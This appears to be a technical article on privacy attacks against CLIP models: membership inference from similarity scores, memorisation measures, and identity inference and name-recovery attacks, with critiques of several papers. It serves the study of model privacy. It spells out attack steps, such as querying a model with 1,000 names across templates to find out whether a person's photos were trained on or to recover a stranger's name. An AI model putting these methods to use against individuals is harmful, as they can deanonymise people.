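Membership inference from similarity scores works much better against CLIP models trained on fewer pairs. Gomez trained three models, on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs, and ran the cosine similarity attack on each with the matched test pairs of CLIP-MIA-Bench. The attack's AUC fell from 0.941 on the smallest model to 0.625 on the next and 0.511, barely better than guessing, on the largest, whose training set is as large as that of OpenAI's CLIP.

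### A hundred times more data

All three models were ViT-B/16 encoders trained for 32 passes over their data in batches of 8,192, with the same learning rate and schedule. They differed only in the number of training pairs, and therefore in the number of updates.

To compare the models, it helps to convert the AUCs into similarity gaps. The similarity gap $\Delta$ is the members' mean score minus the non-members' mean score. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If we draw one member and one non-member at random, the difference between their scores has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

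$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured AUCs under this assumption.

| Training pairs | Updates | AUC | Gap in standard deviations | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
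| 4 million | 15,600 | 0.941 | 2.21 | 45% |
| 40 million | 156,000 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 3.0% |
| 400 million | 1.56 million | 0.511 | 0.039 | 1.1% |

Gomez reports that the gap is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of training pairs $N$. On logarithmic axes, the gap plotted against $1/N$ gives a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be exact proportionality. But the gaps in the table fall by a factor of 4.9 and then by a factor of 11.5, rather than tenfold each time, and a line through them has a slope of only 0.88.

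The most likely explanation is that the scores' standard deviation differed between the models. The slope of 0.99 describes the gap in raw similarity units, while the AUC depends on the gap in standard deviations. Gomez also gives an $R^2$ of 0.997 for the line. If the line is an ordinary fit to three points, that slope and $R^2$ imply that the raw gap fell by factors of about 8 and 12, presumably in that order. The factor of 12 is close to 11.5, and the factor of 8 would become 4.9 if the standard deviation of the smallest model's scores were 1.6 times that of the middle one's. This could easily happen, because a model that memorises some pairs much more than others will have more varied scores among its members.

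However, Gomez predicts all three AUCs with a single standard deviation, estimated on the 40-million-pair model, and says the predicted curve passes through the measured points. With that standard deviation, a gap eight times as wide would give the smallest model an AUC of 0.994, not 0.941, so the prediction seems to fail for that model.

The second drop is compatible with a factor of ten. At 400 million pairs, the gap is so small that the random choice of test pairs noticeably affects the estimate. With 27,000 pairs on each side, the 95% interval runs from about 0.022 to 0.056 standard deviations, so the true drop from the middle model could be anywhere from a factor of 8 to a factor of 20. Results from three models, each trained once, show that the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, but they aren't enough to establish the exact exponent. They also don't show how more passes would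 affect the gap, because all three models made 32.

### The argument for T/N

Gomez also offers a theorem to explain the result. It states that after $T$ passes over $N$ pairs the gap is at most proportional to $T/N$, and it makes three assumptions:

1. Both encoders produce vectors of length one.
2. Changing the weights by a small amount changes a similarity score by at most $L$ times that amount, for some constant $L$.
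3. Each pass makes one update, with step size $\eta$, using the average gradient of all $N$ pairs. This is full-batch gradient descent.

With temperature $\tau$, the limit is

$$\Delta_N\le\frac{2\,\eta\,T L}{\tau N}$$

This explanation applies only to attacks that use the similarity score. Gomez excludes both attacks on gradients and probes for a single memorised face or rare word.

CLIP satisfies the first assumption by construction. The second is reasonable for networks whose weights stay bounded, although $L$ could be very large. No one trains CLIP the way the third assumption describes; the largest of the three models, for example, made 1.56 million updates rather than 32.

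The printed proof is a sketch, and it contains an error even if we grant all three assumptions. The gradient of a single pair's loss has length at most $2L/\tau$, and each update averages $N$ such gradients. One pair's loss therefore moves the weights by at most $2\eta L/(\tau N)$ per pass, or $2\eta TL/(\tau N)$ over the whole training. This bound is correct for one pair, but the sketch also uses it to bound how far all the pairs together move the weights. If 400 million pairs each contribute one 400-millionth of a step in the same direction, the weights move a whole step. The correct bound on the total movement is $2\eta TL/\tau$, which does not contain $N$.

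The sketch needs the wrong limit because it compares a member's score after training with the same pair's score before training. It also assumes that the average score of unseen pairs stays where it was. Neither step can be right for a working CLIP model. Training also raises the scores of well-captioned pairs that the model has never seen, which is why it can classify new pictures at all. And if the weights moved as little as the sketch implies, a model would learn less and less as its training set grew. (A smaller slip is that the last step multiplies by $L$ a second time, so the formula should contain $L^2$. This does not affect how the limit depends on $N$.)

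### Training with and without one pair

A sound proof would compare a model trained on a pair with a model trained on the same data without it. Researchers who study generalisation call this algorithmic stability. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training method uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. They show that the expected difference between the average loss on training data and on new data is then also at most $\epsilon$.

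Their reasoning carries over to similarity scores. Let $f$ be a model trained on $N$ random pairs, one of which is $z$. Let $f'$ be a model trained on the same data, except that another random pair takes the place of $z$. For $f'$, the pair $z$ is an unseen pair from the same source, so on average it gets an ordinary non-member's score. This means that

$$\Delta_N=\mathbb{E}\big[s_f(z)-s_{f'}(z)\big]$$

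On matched data, then, the similarity gap is exactly the average amount by which training on a pair raises that pair's own score.

To bound this amount, we track the distance between the two models' weights. In full-batch training, the two updates differ in one gradient out of $N$. If no pair's gradient is longer than $G$, this adds at most $2\eta G/N$ to the distance in each pass. The distance can also grow because models with different weights get different gradients from the same data. If the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the steps are small, this second effect does not increase the distance, so after $T$ passes the distance is at most $2\eta GT/N$, which has the same $T/N$ factor as the theorem.

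Because CLIP's loss is not convex, the distance may grow by a factor of up to $1+\eta\beta$ per pass, where $\beta$ measures how quickly gradients change as the weights change. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.1, the limit after 32 passes is about six times the convex one, but it still falls as $1/N$. So someone could probably repair the theorem for full-batch training, but they would also have to account for how replacing a pair changes the wrong captions for every other image.

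The repair does not extend to training in batches. With batches of $B$ pairs, one pass makes $N/B$ updates. Each pair takes part in one of them, and its gradient has a weight of $1/B$ there, not $1/N$. Over $T$ passes, one pair's loss can therefore move the weights directly by up to

$$\frac{\eta\,T\,G}{B}$$

A pair's total weight in training does not depend on the training set size, $N$. In the experiment, training used each pair 32 times, with a weight of 1/8,192 each time, whether the set held 4 million pairs or 400 million.

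At a fixed step size, a pass in batches moves the weights in roughly the same direction as one full-batch update, but about $N/B$ times as far, which is 490 times for the smallest training set and 49,000 times for the largest. Gomez's argument that the two have the same effect on average therefore fails at a fixed step size. The factor of $N/B$ cancels the $1/N$ in the theorem.

Known results on stability do not fill the hole. For convex losses and batches of one example, Hardt and colleagues prove a limit proportional to the sum of all the step sizes divided by $N$. With a fixed number of passes and a fixed step size, this sum grows in proportion to $N$, so the limit is the same for every size of training set. For non-convex losses, their proof needs step sizes that shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, where $t$ counts the updates and $c$ is a constant. If the number of updates grows with $N$,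 the limit then falls as

$$N^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$$

With $\beta c=1$, ten times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of only 3.2. The learning rate in the CLIP experiment followed a cosine curve over the whole training run, so it does not meet even this condition. The proofs also assume that each example has its own loss, which is not the case with a contrastive loss.

These are all upper limits on the gap, so the gap can shrink as the training set grows even if the limits stay the same. Gomez's measurement still holds, but the theorem does not explain it.

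### Overwriting, neighbours and capacity

A simple alternative explanation is that later updates overwrite earlier ones. After a pair's last appearance, training continues on other pairs for half a pass on average, which is about 240 updates for the smallest model and 24,000 for the largest.

Suppose each appearance raises a pair's score by $r$, and each later update removes a share $\rho$ of whatever remains of that increase. Any given update includes a particular pair with probability $B/N$. Adding up what is left from all past updates gives an average gap of about

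$$\Delta_N\approx\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{r}{\rho}$$

The gap follows a $1/N$ law in ordinary batch training. With invented values of $r = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.0001$, it is 0.002 at 400 million pairs and 0.02 at 40 million. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, these gaps are 0.04 and 0.4 standard deviations, close to what the AUCs imply. At 4 million pairs, the formula gives 4.1 standard deviations, well above the 2.2 in the table. The formula probably overestimates the gap here because once the model has learned a pair well, the pair's loss is small and further appearances raise its score by less than $r$.

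Hardt and colleagues prove a result of this kind for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Updates on the data that the two models share then pull their weights closer together, and the limit falls as $1/N$ no matter how long training lasts. Overwriting in CLIP is still a guess, but anyone with the training order could check it. If it happens, pairs from the end of the last pass should have a larger gap than pairs from its beginning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cites earlier work on how models forget training examples, including the effect of a falling learning rate. A falling rate should matter here too, because it makes the very last updates too small to overwrite much.

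Another possibility is that training on any one pair changes the model less when the training set is large. The slope of a pair's loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the true caption's softmax share. A model that has already trained on thousands of captioned apples will give the next one's caption a high share immediately, so training on it will hardly change the model. *InfCLIP* (2026) provides some evidence for this from CC3M. It finds a rank correlation of −0.60 between how strongly the other training pairs support a given pair and that pair's CLIPMem value, so pairs with more support from similar ones tend to be memorized less. This comparison is within one dataset, though, and does not show how much of the decline between 4 million and 400 million pairs this effect explains.

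The model's size may also matter. A CLIP model of this type has about 150 million weights, which is 37 per training pair with 4 million pairs but less than half a weight per pair with 400 million. All three explanations may be partly right. An experiment could begin to separate them by varying the number of passes and the number of pairs independently, so that the number of updates no longer rises with the amount of data.

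### Which pairs CLIP memorises most

The similarity gap is an average, and training raises some pairs' scores far more than others'. CLIPMem measures the effect for individual pairs by comparing a model $f$ trained on a pair with a model $g$ that was not. Wang and colleagues trained each model on 70,000 pairs from MSCOCO. The training set for $f$ included 5,000 pairs that were not used to train $g$, and a further group was kept out of both training sets.

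As expected, pairs that only $f$ trained on had a positive average CLIPMem of 0.438, with a maximum of 0.91, while pairs that only $g$ trained on had negative values. Pairs common to both models scored about the same as pairs neither had seen, because both models had trained on them, leaving no difference to detect. A larger model, ViT-Large, had a slightly higher average of 0.457.

Wang and colleagues also applied an older measure to each encoder separately, based on how close together the encoder places altered copies of an image or different captions for it. Its highest values were 0.65 for the image encoder and 0.73 for the text encoder, and there was heavy overlap between the values for shared pairs and those for pairs that only $f$ trained on. Memorisation seems to show most clearly in the match between image and caption, which a similarity score measures.

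Wang and colleagues divide every value by the range between the highest and lowest in the dataset, so these numbers are not differences in cosine similarity, and averages from different experiments are hard to compare. This affects the test in which each model saw seven million pairs from YFCC100M, a collection of photographs with their owners' descriptions, only once. The average CLIPMem was 0.425, almost the same as after 100 passes over 70,000 pairs, although by the $T/N$ rule the effect should have been 10,000 times smaller. Dividing by the range could hide a large drop, but only if the effect remained clearly larger than the chance differences between $f$ and $g$.

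A single appearance among seven million pairs apparently left a measurable trace, and batch size may be part of the reason. The main CLIPMem experiments used batches of 128. If this one did too, each pair had 64 times as much weight in its update as in Gomez's experiment. CLIPMem is also far more sensitive than an attack on raw scores, because it compares each pair with itself, which removes the differences between easy and difficult pairs.

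The pairs with the highest values had vague or wrong captions, or unusual images. In MSCOCO, one was captioned "A person is taken in this very picture", while a pair among the lowest values was captioned "A yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves". The top ten in the single-pass test included a photograph described as "Day Four set here. Entire Japan collection here."

Such captions have this effect because of how the loss works. Nothing in the Japan photograph connects it to its caption, and the model can't learn the connection from other pairs. The true caption's share $p$ therefore stays low, so the pair's gradient stays almost at full strength every time the pair appears. The model can lower this pair's loss only by learning something specific to it.

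### Recovering objects the caption leaves out

In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) looked for memorised image details instead. They used the test described earlier, which checks how many of a training image's objects reappear in the public images closest to its caption. They trained two CLIP models on separate random samples of a collection, took captions from the first model's sample, and used a program to detect the objects in all the images.

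Suppose a training photograph captioned "a busy kitchen" shows a pot, an apron, a bottle and a plate. If the images the first model retrieves contain eight kinds of object, including three of these four, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 3/4. If the second model's images also contain eight kinds but only one of the four, its precision is 1/8 and its recall is 1/4. For a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues report the share of pairs on which the first model does better minus the share on which it does worse, which should be about zero without memorisation.

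With 10 million training pairs from a filtered version of LAION, the difference was 9.1 percentage points for precision and 9.2 for recall. It was larger with 1 million pairs and smaller with 50 million. Stock photographs from Shutterstock showed a similar pattern. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the decline to better generalisation, but did not test that separately. They also found that more training passes increased memorisation, which is consistent with the $T$ in $T/N$.

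They conclude that CLIP memorises even when it generalises well. This is consistent with the near-zero gap at 400 million pairs, because their models made 200 passes over much smaller collections. The value of $T/N$ for their 50-million-pair model is five times that of Gomez's 40-million-pair model and half that of the 4-million-pair one. If the ratio is any guide, the cosine similarity attack would also have found a fairly clear signal in their 50-million-pair model.

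Memorisation was also very uneven, which matters more for rare cases. When Jayaraman and colleagues ranked training pairs by how close the caption was to its nearest public image, the precision and recall gaps for the top ten could exceed 0.3. They also ranked pairs by how many objects the first model got right, and again found very large gaps at the top. This second ranking exaggerates the effect because it selects pairs on which the first model did well, including those where it was lucky. The ranking by distance does not have this problem, but ten pairs is a very small sample.

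Repeated pictures probably do not explain these cases. Jayaraman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from LAION before training and kept only one image per caption from Shutterstock, which cut the Shutterstock collection from 239 million to about 103 million pairs. They had to do this because a copy in the second model's sample would hide memorisation, and a copy in the public set would exaggerate it. Their results therefore show that a CLIP model can strongly memorise some pairs without copies, but they do not show how much copies would add to memorisation.

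Training a second model is impractical for anyone studying a finished one. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a language model that compares captions. For each training caption, the language model finds similar captions in the public set, and the objects in their images serve as the prediction. On a CLIP model trained on 40 million Shutterstock pairs, the precision difference was 0.06 with a second CLIP model and 0.07 with the language model. The difference was also 0.07 for a public CLIP model trained on 15 million YFCC pairs.

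The two methods agree well on averages but less well on individual pictures. Even in the most favourable setting, the objects that the language model and the second CLIP model correctly predicted for a picture overlapped by only 84% on average. The overlap fell when Kokhlikyan and colleagues used fewer retrieved images or fewer objects. The shortcut is suitable for comparing whole models, but a high value for one photograph is weak evidence that the model memorised it.

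### Copies and mismatched captions

Pairs that occur many times in the training set should be easier to detect than the average pair, because the model trains on them once per copy in each pass. If ten copies have the same effect as ten times as many passes, the gap for a pair with ten copies in a model trained on 400 million pairs would be 0.39 standard deviations instead of 0.039, and the AUC would be 0.61. On the same assumption, pairs with 57 copies would be as easy to detect as ordinary pairs are in the model trained on 4 million pairs.

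This is a rough extrapolation. The model may learn less from each additional copy of a picture, and copies with different captions push the picture's embedding towards different texts. For language models, at least, *Unmasking the Secret Code* describes repetition as a big factor in memorisation and notes that removing duplicates can reduce it.

A pair with a mismatched caption can be strongly memorised and still have a low score. In the earlier example, non-members scored 0.24 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold was 0.356. A photograph with an irrelevant caption might score 0.10 with a model that was not trained on the pair and 0.20 with one that was. Training would have raised the score by two standard deviations, but the cosine similarity attack would still miss the pair because 0.20 is below even the non-members' average.

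The results at 400 million pairs do not rule out such cases. An AUC of 0.511 could mean that training raised every member's score very slightly. The AUC would also be 0.511 if 2.2% of members scored above all non-members and the rest gained nothing, but the attack would then have found about 3.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, rather than the 1.07% it found. A small group of members may instead have risen from very low scores to ordinary ones. This would raise the AUC without giving more members high scores, so it is consistent with both published numbers. The group is probably small in this training set, however, because Gomez kept only the top 40% of pairs by CLIP score, which removes most irrelevant captions.

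An attacker with score-only access could look for such pairs by comparing captions. For the Japan photograph, the attacker would collect 1,000 similar descriptions from other people's albums and score the picture with each one and with the real description. None of these texts describes what is in the picture, so a model that wasn't trained on the pair is unlikely to rank the real one near the top. If it does rank there, the model may have trained on the pair. This test takes 1,001 scores and no reference model. The attacker would still have to rule out ordinary reasons for a high score, such as the word "Japan" matching a temple in the picture.

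No published experiment seems to have tested copied or miscaptioned pairs in a web-scale CLIP model using only similarity scores. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested membership inference on conversations that had been added to a language model's training data 1, 4 or 16 times, some with random tokens attached. To adapt this method to CLIP, someone training a model could shuffle the captions of several thousand pairs, add half of the pairs to the training set in 1, 4 or 16 copies, and keep the other half out. Members and non-members would then have equally irrelevant captions, so a blind baseline could not separate them.

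## Inferring whether a person was in the training data

At web scale, attacks on single image-caption pairs do barely better than guessing, but a CLIP model's scores can still reveal a good deal about which people its training data named. Identity inference tests whether the developers used any data about a given person. The attacker has the person's name and some photographs of them, which don't have to be in the training set, so a positive result doesn't identify the pictures that the developers used.

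The attacks rely on the model having learned to connect a face with a name, so they don't detect every use of a person's data. If a developer trained on a hundred of someone's holiday pictures, all captioned "beach day", a test that uses the person's name would probably not detect that the pictures were used.

### The Identity Inference Attack

Hintersdorf and colleagues designed the first such attack on CLIP. It works as follows:

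1. The attacker collects up to 30 photographs of the person and makes a list of 1,000 names, one of which is the true name. The others are distractor names.
2. The attacker puts each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "X at a gala" and "actor X".
3. For each photograph and template, the attacker notes which name gets the highest similarity score.
4. For each template, the attacker takes the name that won for the most photographs.
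5. The attacker counts the templates for which this is the true name. If there is at least one, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

If $c_k(n)$ is template $k$ filled in with name $n$, the choice in step 3 is

$$\hat n(x,k)=\arg\max_{n}\; s\big(x,c_k(n)\big)$$

The table shows one template with three names and invented scores. The person's real name is Marta Wolny.

| | "a photo of Marta Wolny" | "a photo of Linda Hayes" | "a photo of Robert Price" |
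|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Photo 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Photo 3 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The true name scores highest for two of the three photographs, so this template counts. Photo 3 scores higher than photo 2 with every name, but this doesn't affect the result because the attack only compares scores within a row. A full test takes 30 × 21 × 1,000 = 630,000 scores per person.

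For their web-scale test, Hintersdorf and colleagues attacked three models trained on LAION-400M. They searched LAION's captions for the names of 507 actors from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found all of them. To find non-members, they picked 18 European actors whom English-language websites were less likely to mention, and eight were absent from the captions. They then removed everyone with 300 or more appearances, which left 144 members and the eight non-members.

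The attack found more than 69% of the members in each model and produced no false positives, but eight non-members are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 31%, the attack would have a 5% chance of misclassifying none of the eight.

A second experiment used CC3M, in which general words replace the names in captions, so Hintersdorf and colleagues could control which names the models learned. They used a face classifier to choose 200 celebrities who seemed to appear least in CC3M's pictures, added captioned photographs of 100 of them, and left out the other 100. They trained 18 models, using three image encoders and between 1 and 75 pictures per person.

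With 75 pictures per person, the attack found over 95% of the people who were in the training data, with a false-positive rate below 1.8%. With ten pictures per person, it found about two thirds of them on the ViT-B/32 model. It still found 24.9% when each person had only one picture among 2.8 million pairs, although the model was trained for 50 passes over the data.

### Thirty photographs are not thirty independent tests

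Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that false positives are very unlikely to occur by chance. They reason that if a model has a 1/1,000 chance of picking the right name out of 1,000 for one photograph, its chance of doing so for all of $k$ photographs is $(1/1000)^k$.

This calculation requires the choices for different photographs to be independent, but photographs of the same person resemble each other, and CLIP is fairly good at recognising faces. *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) reports that a ViT-L/14 model identified 80.95% of faces correctly on its first guess, compared with 87.61% for a dedicated face-recognition program. A model that gives a certain name the highest score for one picture of a stranger will often do the same for other pictures of them.

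In the extreme case, the model predicts the same name for all 30 photographs, so together they provide no more evidence than one. The chance of a false positive is then 1/1,000 per template, and at most 21/1,000, or 2.1%, across all 21 templates. The low but nonzero false-positive rates on the CC3M models are much closer to these figures than to $(1/1000)^k$, which is practically zero for even a few photographs.

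### A test with a thousand non-members

Webster and Furon repeated the attack on a much larger scale, with models trained on LAION-2B. They used photographs of about 8,000 people from VGGFace2, roughly a quarter of whom are not white, whereas they counted only 46 non-white people in FaceScrub. The members were the roughly 7,000 people whose names occurred more than ten times in LAION-2B's captions, and the non-members were the other 1,000 or so.

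They compared three versions of the attack, each needing roughly the same number of scores per person. The first copied the older method, with 20 templates and 1,000 names. The second used a single template and 20,000 names. The third used about a million names, taken from Wikipedia's articles on living people, but ten photographs per person instead of several hundred. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% and, after the slash, at 0.25%.

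| Model | 1,000 names | 20,000 names | About 1 million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 54.5% / 13.5% | 57.2% / 24.5% | 52.8% / 25.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 44.6% / 19.6% | 56.1% / 36.0% | 57.9% / 36.4% |
| ViT-G/14 | 55.4% / 16.7% | 60.1% / 22.9% | 60.8% / 34.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 54.0% / 21.4% | 55.8% / 23.9% | 59.6% / 25.1% |

In Gomez's matched test, the best attack on single pairs found 1.75% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The two tests used different models and different kinds of non-members, but those differences can hardly explain a gap between under 2% and over 50%.

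If only 1,000 of 100,000 people tested were members, as in the earlier photographer example, most of the people flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would still be non-members. At 0.25%, the attack would wrongly flag about 250 non-members and correctly flag between 135 and 364 members, depending on the model and the version of the attack. The results at 0.25% are less certain because they depend on the two or three highest attack scores among the 1,000 non-members in the evaluation.

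### Why a longer list of names helps

A model can pick the right name for a stranger if only a few names on the list suit the person's appearance. Suppose a photograph rules out all but a share $q$ of $N$ distractor names, and the model chooses at random among the names that remain. The chance that it picks the true name is

$$\frac{1}{1+qN}$$

If a woman's Korean name is listed with 999 names common in America, two of which are also Korean, a model that has never seen her has a one in three chance of choosing correctly by picking among the Korean names. If the list instead has 19,999 other names and 1% of them are Korean, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

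Webster and Furon give this as the likely reason for the older method's false positives on VGGFace2, whose people are more diverse than FaceScrub's. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect, because the second version of the attack also used fewer templates and the third used fewer photographs. Wikipedia names might also help because many belong to people whose pictures are in LAION-2B, so the model may match a stranger's face to the name of someone who looks similar.

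A longer list also makes members harder to find, because the true name has more competitors, including people with the same surname. This may partly explain why the result for ViT-B/32 at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 57.2% with 20,000 names to 52.8% with a million. The smaller number of photographs may also have contributed.

### Names are not random guesses

The attack's statistical argument assumes that a model that never trained on a person picks a name at random, but faces contain information about names. In *The Hidden Sides of Names*, classifiers for 100 common first names in the United States predicted the names of people in photographs far more accurately than chance. Name-based features also helped predict people's sex and age. CLIP could learn similar patterns from captions about other people, for example that women called Doris tend to be old.

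Hintersdorf and colleagues used male and female first names equally often in their list, so a model that recognises a person's sex is choosing among only about 500 names. This alone doubles the 2.1% limit on false positives to 4.2%. Age and ethnicity can narrow the choice much further.

Hintersdorf et al. and Webster and Furon both say that the distractor names should be "culturally similar" to the true one. But the original experiments used one list of American names for everyone, including the eight European non-members. This mismatch should have made false positives more likely for those eight, but there were none, which is mildly reassuring.

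Even a well-matched list doesn't rule out every false positive. A model trained on many pictures of a famous actor might pick the right name for his daughter because she resembles him and has his surname. A photograph may also show the person's name, on a conference badge or a football shirt, and CLIP can read some of the text in pictures. Cropping tightly around the head would remove most such text.

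An attacker could check whether a name is the model's default for a certain type of face. For Marta Wolny, the attacker would run the same test on photographs of other women of similar age and appearance. If her name often scores highest for them too, its top score on her own photographs is weak evidence that she was in the training data. The check needs only similarity scores, but the attacker has to find suitable photographs of strangers.

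Someone who publishes photographs under a randomly drawn pseudonym could satisfy the assumption exactly. If the other candidate pseudonyms came from the same draw, the real one would be no more likely than the others to score highest on a model that never trained on the person. Zhang and colleagues recommend random codes based on the same idea for proving that a developer used someone's data.

### Captions as a record of who was in the data

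Both web-scale studies use captions to decide who is a member, which can mislabel people. A person's name may appear in the caption of a picture that doesn't show them, such as a picture of a novelist's book or of someone else with the same name. A person may also appear in pictures whose captions don't name them.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), a study of image generators, measured the second problem by searching for celebrities' faces in 100,000 random LAION images. It concludes that caption matching misses very little, at most 0.051%, but that is a share of all 100,000 images, not of a given person's images. In the worst case, Abraham Lincoln appeared in 52 images and only one caption mentioned him, so caption matching missed 98% of his pictures. The sample is also too small to show much about less famous people. Someone with 30 uncaptioned pictures among 400 million would have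 less than a 1% chance of appearing in it.

Training pictures of a person that aren't paired with the person's name affect how to interpret a negative result more than they affect the attack's measured success. The model can't learn the name from these pictures, so the attack correctly finds no link between face and name. But the developers did use data about the person, so a negative result doesn't show that the person was absent from the training data.

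Webster and Furon's cut-off of ten mentions probably has a larger effect on the measurements. Their non-members include people whose names occur up to ten times in the captions, and CLIP can learn from that few examples. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) looked at 29 classes of objects and animals that appeared fewer than ten times in the captions of a 15-million-pair training set. In a test with 1,000 classes, the CLIP model trained on that set recognised 12 of the 29 with at least 50% accuracy. Six of the 29 were mentioned only once, and the model got 82% of the pictures right for one of these and 72% for another.

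Some of the attack's "false positives" may therefore be correct. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1% allows only ten errors. If the model has learned ten of these people from a few captioned pictures, they could account for all ten errors, and the evaluator would have to set the threshold too high. This would make the attack look worse than it is, particularly at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. Namesakes and book covers among the members would also make it look worse, because the attack would be marked wrong for missing people who were never in the pictures.

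The same study found that the model recognised the Kuvasz, a dog breed, in 48% of pictures of the breed, although a search of the captions for class names and their synonyms found no mention of it. The search may have missed some mentions. The model could also have worked by elimination, if it could recognise most of the other breeds and matched an unfamiliar dog to the unfamiliar name. An identity attack could produce false positives in the same way when the true name is the only unfamiliar one on the list of candidates.

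### Recovering names, and models trained on blurred faces

Webster and Furon also tested whether CLIP's scores could reveal the name of an unknown person shown in a set of photographs, whereas identity inference starts with a known name. With more than a million candidate names, they recovered about a third of the VGGFace2 names from the most vulnerable model, ViT-G/14, with fewer than 0.5% of their answers wrong. From ViT-H/14, they recovered less than 1% at the same error limit, but 38.6% when they allowed 5% of answers to be wrong. Without a list of candidates, they recovered between 5% and 8% of names with 5% of answers wrong, depending on the model.

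Recovering a person's name from a photograph is a more serious privacy problem than membership inference, because it could let someone identify strangers. It is also easier to measure, because Webster and Furon know who is in each photograph and can check whether a recovered name is right without searching any captions.

They used this test to audit models from the DataComp project, whose developers blurred faces before training to protect privacy. At 95% precision, they recovered 29.8% of names from a ViT-H/14 model trained on DataComp, compared with 38.6% for the same architecture trained on LAION-2B without blurring. To see which parts of the pictures the models relied on, they repeated the test with only the face visible and with only the face heavily blurred. The table gives the share of names recovered at 95% precision.

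| Model and training data | Original photographs | Face only | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B, faces not blurred | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp, faces blurred | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp, faces blurred | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

The ViT-L/14 model did poorly with the face alone, so it seems to have relied heavily on hair, head shape or other surroundings. But it did even worse when the test photographs had blurred faces, so it must also have used the face. Webster and Furon conclude that DataComp's blurring was probably too weak. The face detector may instead have missed some faces and left them unblurred, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

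The exact percentages are less certain than the overall result. For the same ViT-L/14 model, Webster and Furon's main comparison gives about 25% at 95% precision, not 36.3%. The two identical values for ViT-B/16 also look odd, since cropping the photographs should have changed the result at least slightly.

### Auditing with text alone

UMID, by Cheng and colleagues, is a text-only method for auditors who have the model's weights. It runs a gradient search from each of 100 random images to find an image that matches the person's name. It then measures the average similarity between the final images and the name, and how much the images' embeddings differ from one another. If the model has learned what the person looks like, the average similarity should be higher and the embeddings should differ less.

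UMID also computes these numbers for 100 strings of random characters, which are almost certainly absent from the training data. It trains four anomaly detectors on the results. If at least three of them flag a name's results as unusual, UMID classifies the person as a member.

The tests followed Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiment, using CLIP models trained on CC3M plus photographs of 100 celebrities, with another 100 as non-members. On a ResNet-50 model that had seen one picture per person, UMID found 98% of members with a precision of 0.86. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of non-members. On ViT-B/32, it found 64% of members and wrongly flagged about 26% of non-members. In a separate test where 10% of the people were members, Cheng and colleagues report that it found 90% of members and wrongly flagged 3.2% of non-members.

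There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) had already described nearly the same method, and the two papers' text-only results for ResNet-50 with one picture per person are identical to four decimals. This is surprising because the papers report different step sizes and numbers of gibberish strings. The later figures therefore shouldn't count as a replication. Li and colleagues also assume that the auditor doesn't know the model's weights, although their method follows gradients too.

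The comparison with the older attack is also doubtful. Cheng and colleagues gave the older attack three photographs per person instead of 30, and report that it found about 40% of members on ResNet-50 whether the model had trained on 1 or 75 pictures of each person. In the original experiments, the number of training pictures made a very large difference. The reported precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.40 would give 61% accuracy on a balanced test, but they report 68%. UMID's reported speed is also implausible, since 100 searches of 1,000 steps each in 0.63 seconds would be about 160,000 gradient steps a second on four consumer graphics cards.

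UMID's results for ResNet-50 also hardly changed between 1 and 75 training pictures per person. A method that detects memorised faces should work better when the model has seen more pictures of each face. UMID may instead mainly detect whether the name occurred in the captions at all, whatever the pictures showed.

The tests partly control for fame, because members and non-members were all celebrities with ordinary names. Using gibberish as the reference is a bigger problem. CC3M's captions contain almost no names, so a model trained on it may treat an unfamiliar name much like random characters. On the open web, "Marta" and "Wolny" appear in many captions about other people, so a model trained on those captions might respond to "Marta Wolny" very differently from gibberish even if it never trained on a picture of her. Cheng and colleagues did not test models trained on LAION, because they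 considered its membership labels unreliable.

They did try replacing the gibberish with invented names such as "Karinix" and "Zylogene", to make the queries harder for a model's operator to filter out. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in the CLIP tests, which used a version of UMID that also compares the final images with a real photograph outside the model. This partially controls for how name-like the text is, but the invented names sound more like names of medicines than of people. A better reference would combine real first names and surnames that never occur together in the training data.

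The theoretical argument for UMID doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that the embedding of a non-member's name points in no particular direction. Cheng and colleagues checked this by comparing such embeddings with random vectors, and found similarities close to zero. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any vector has near-zero similarity to random vectors, so members' names would pass the same check.

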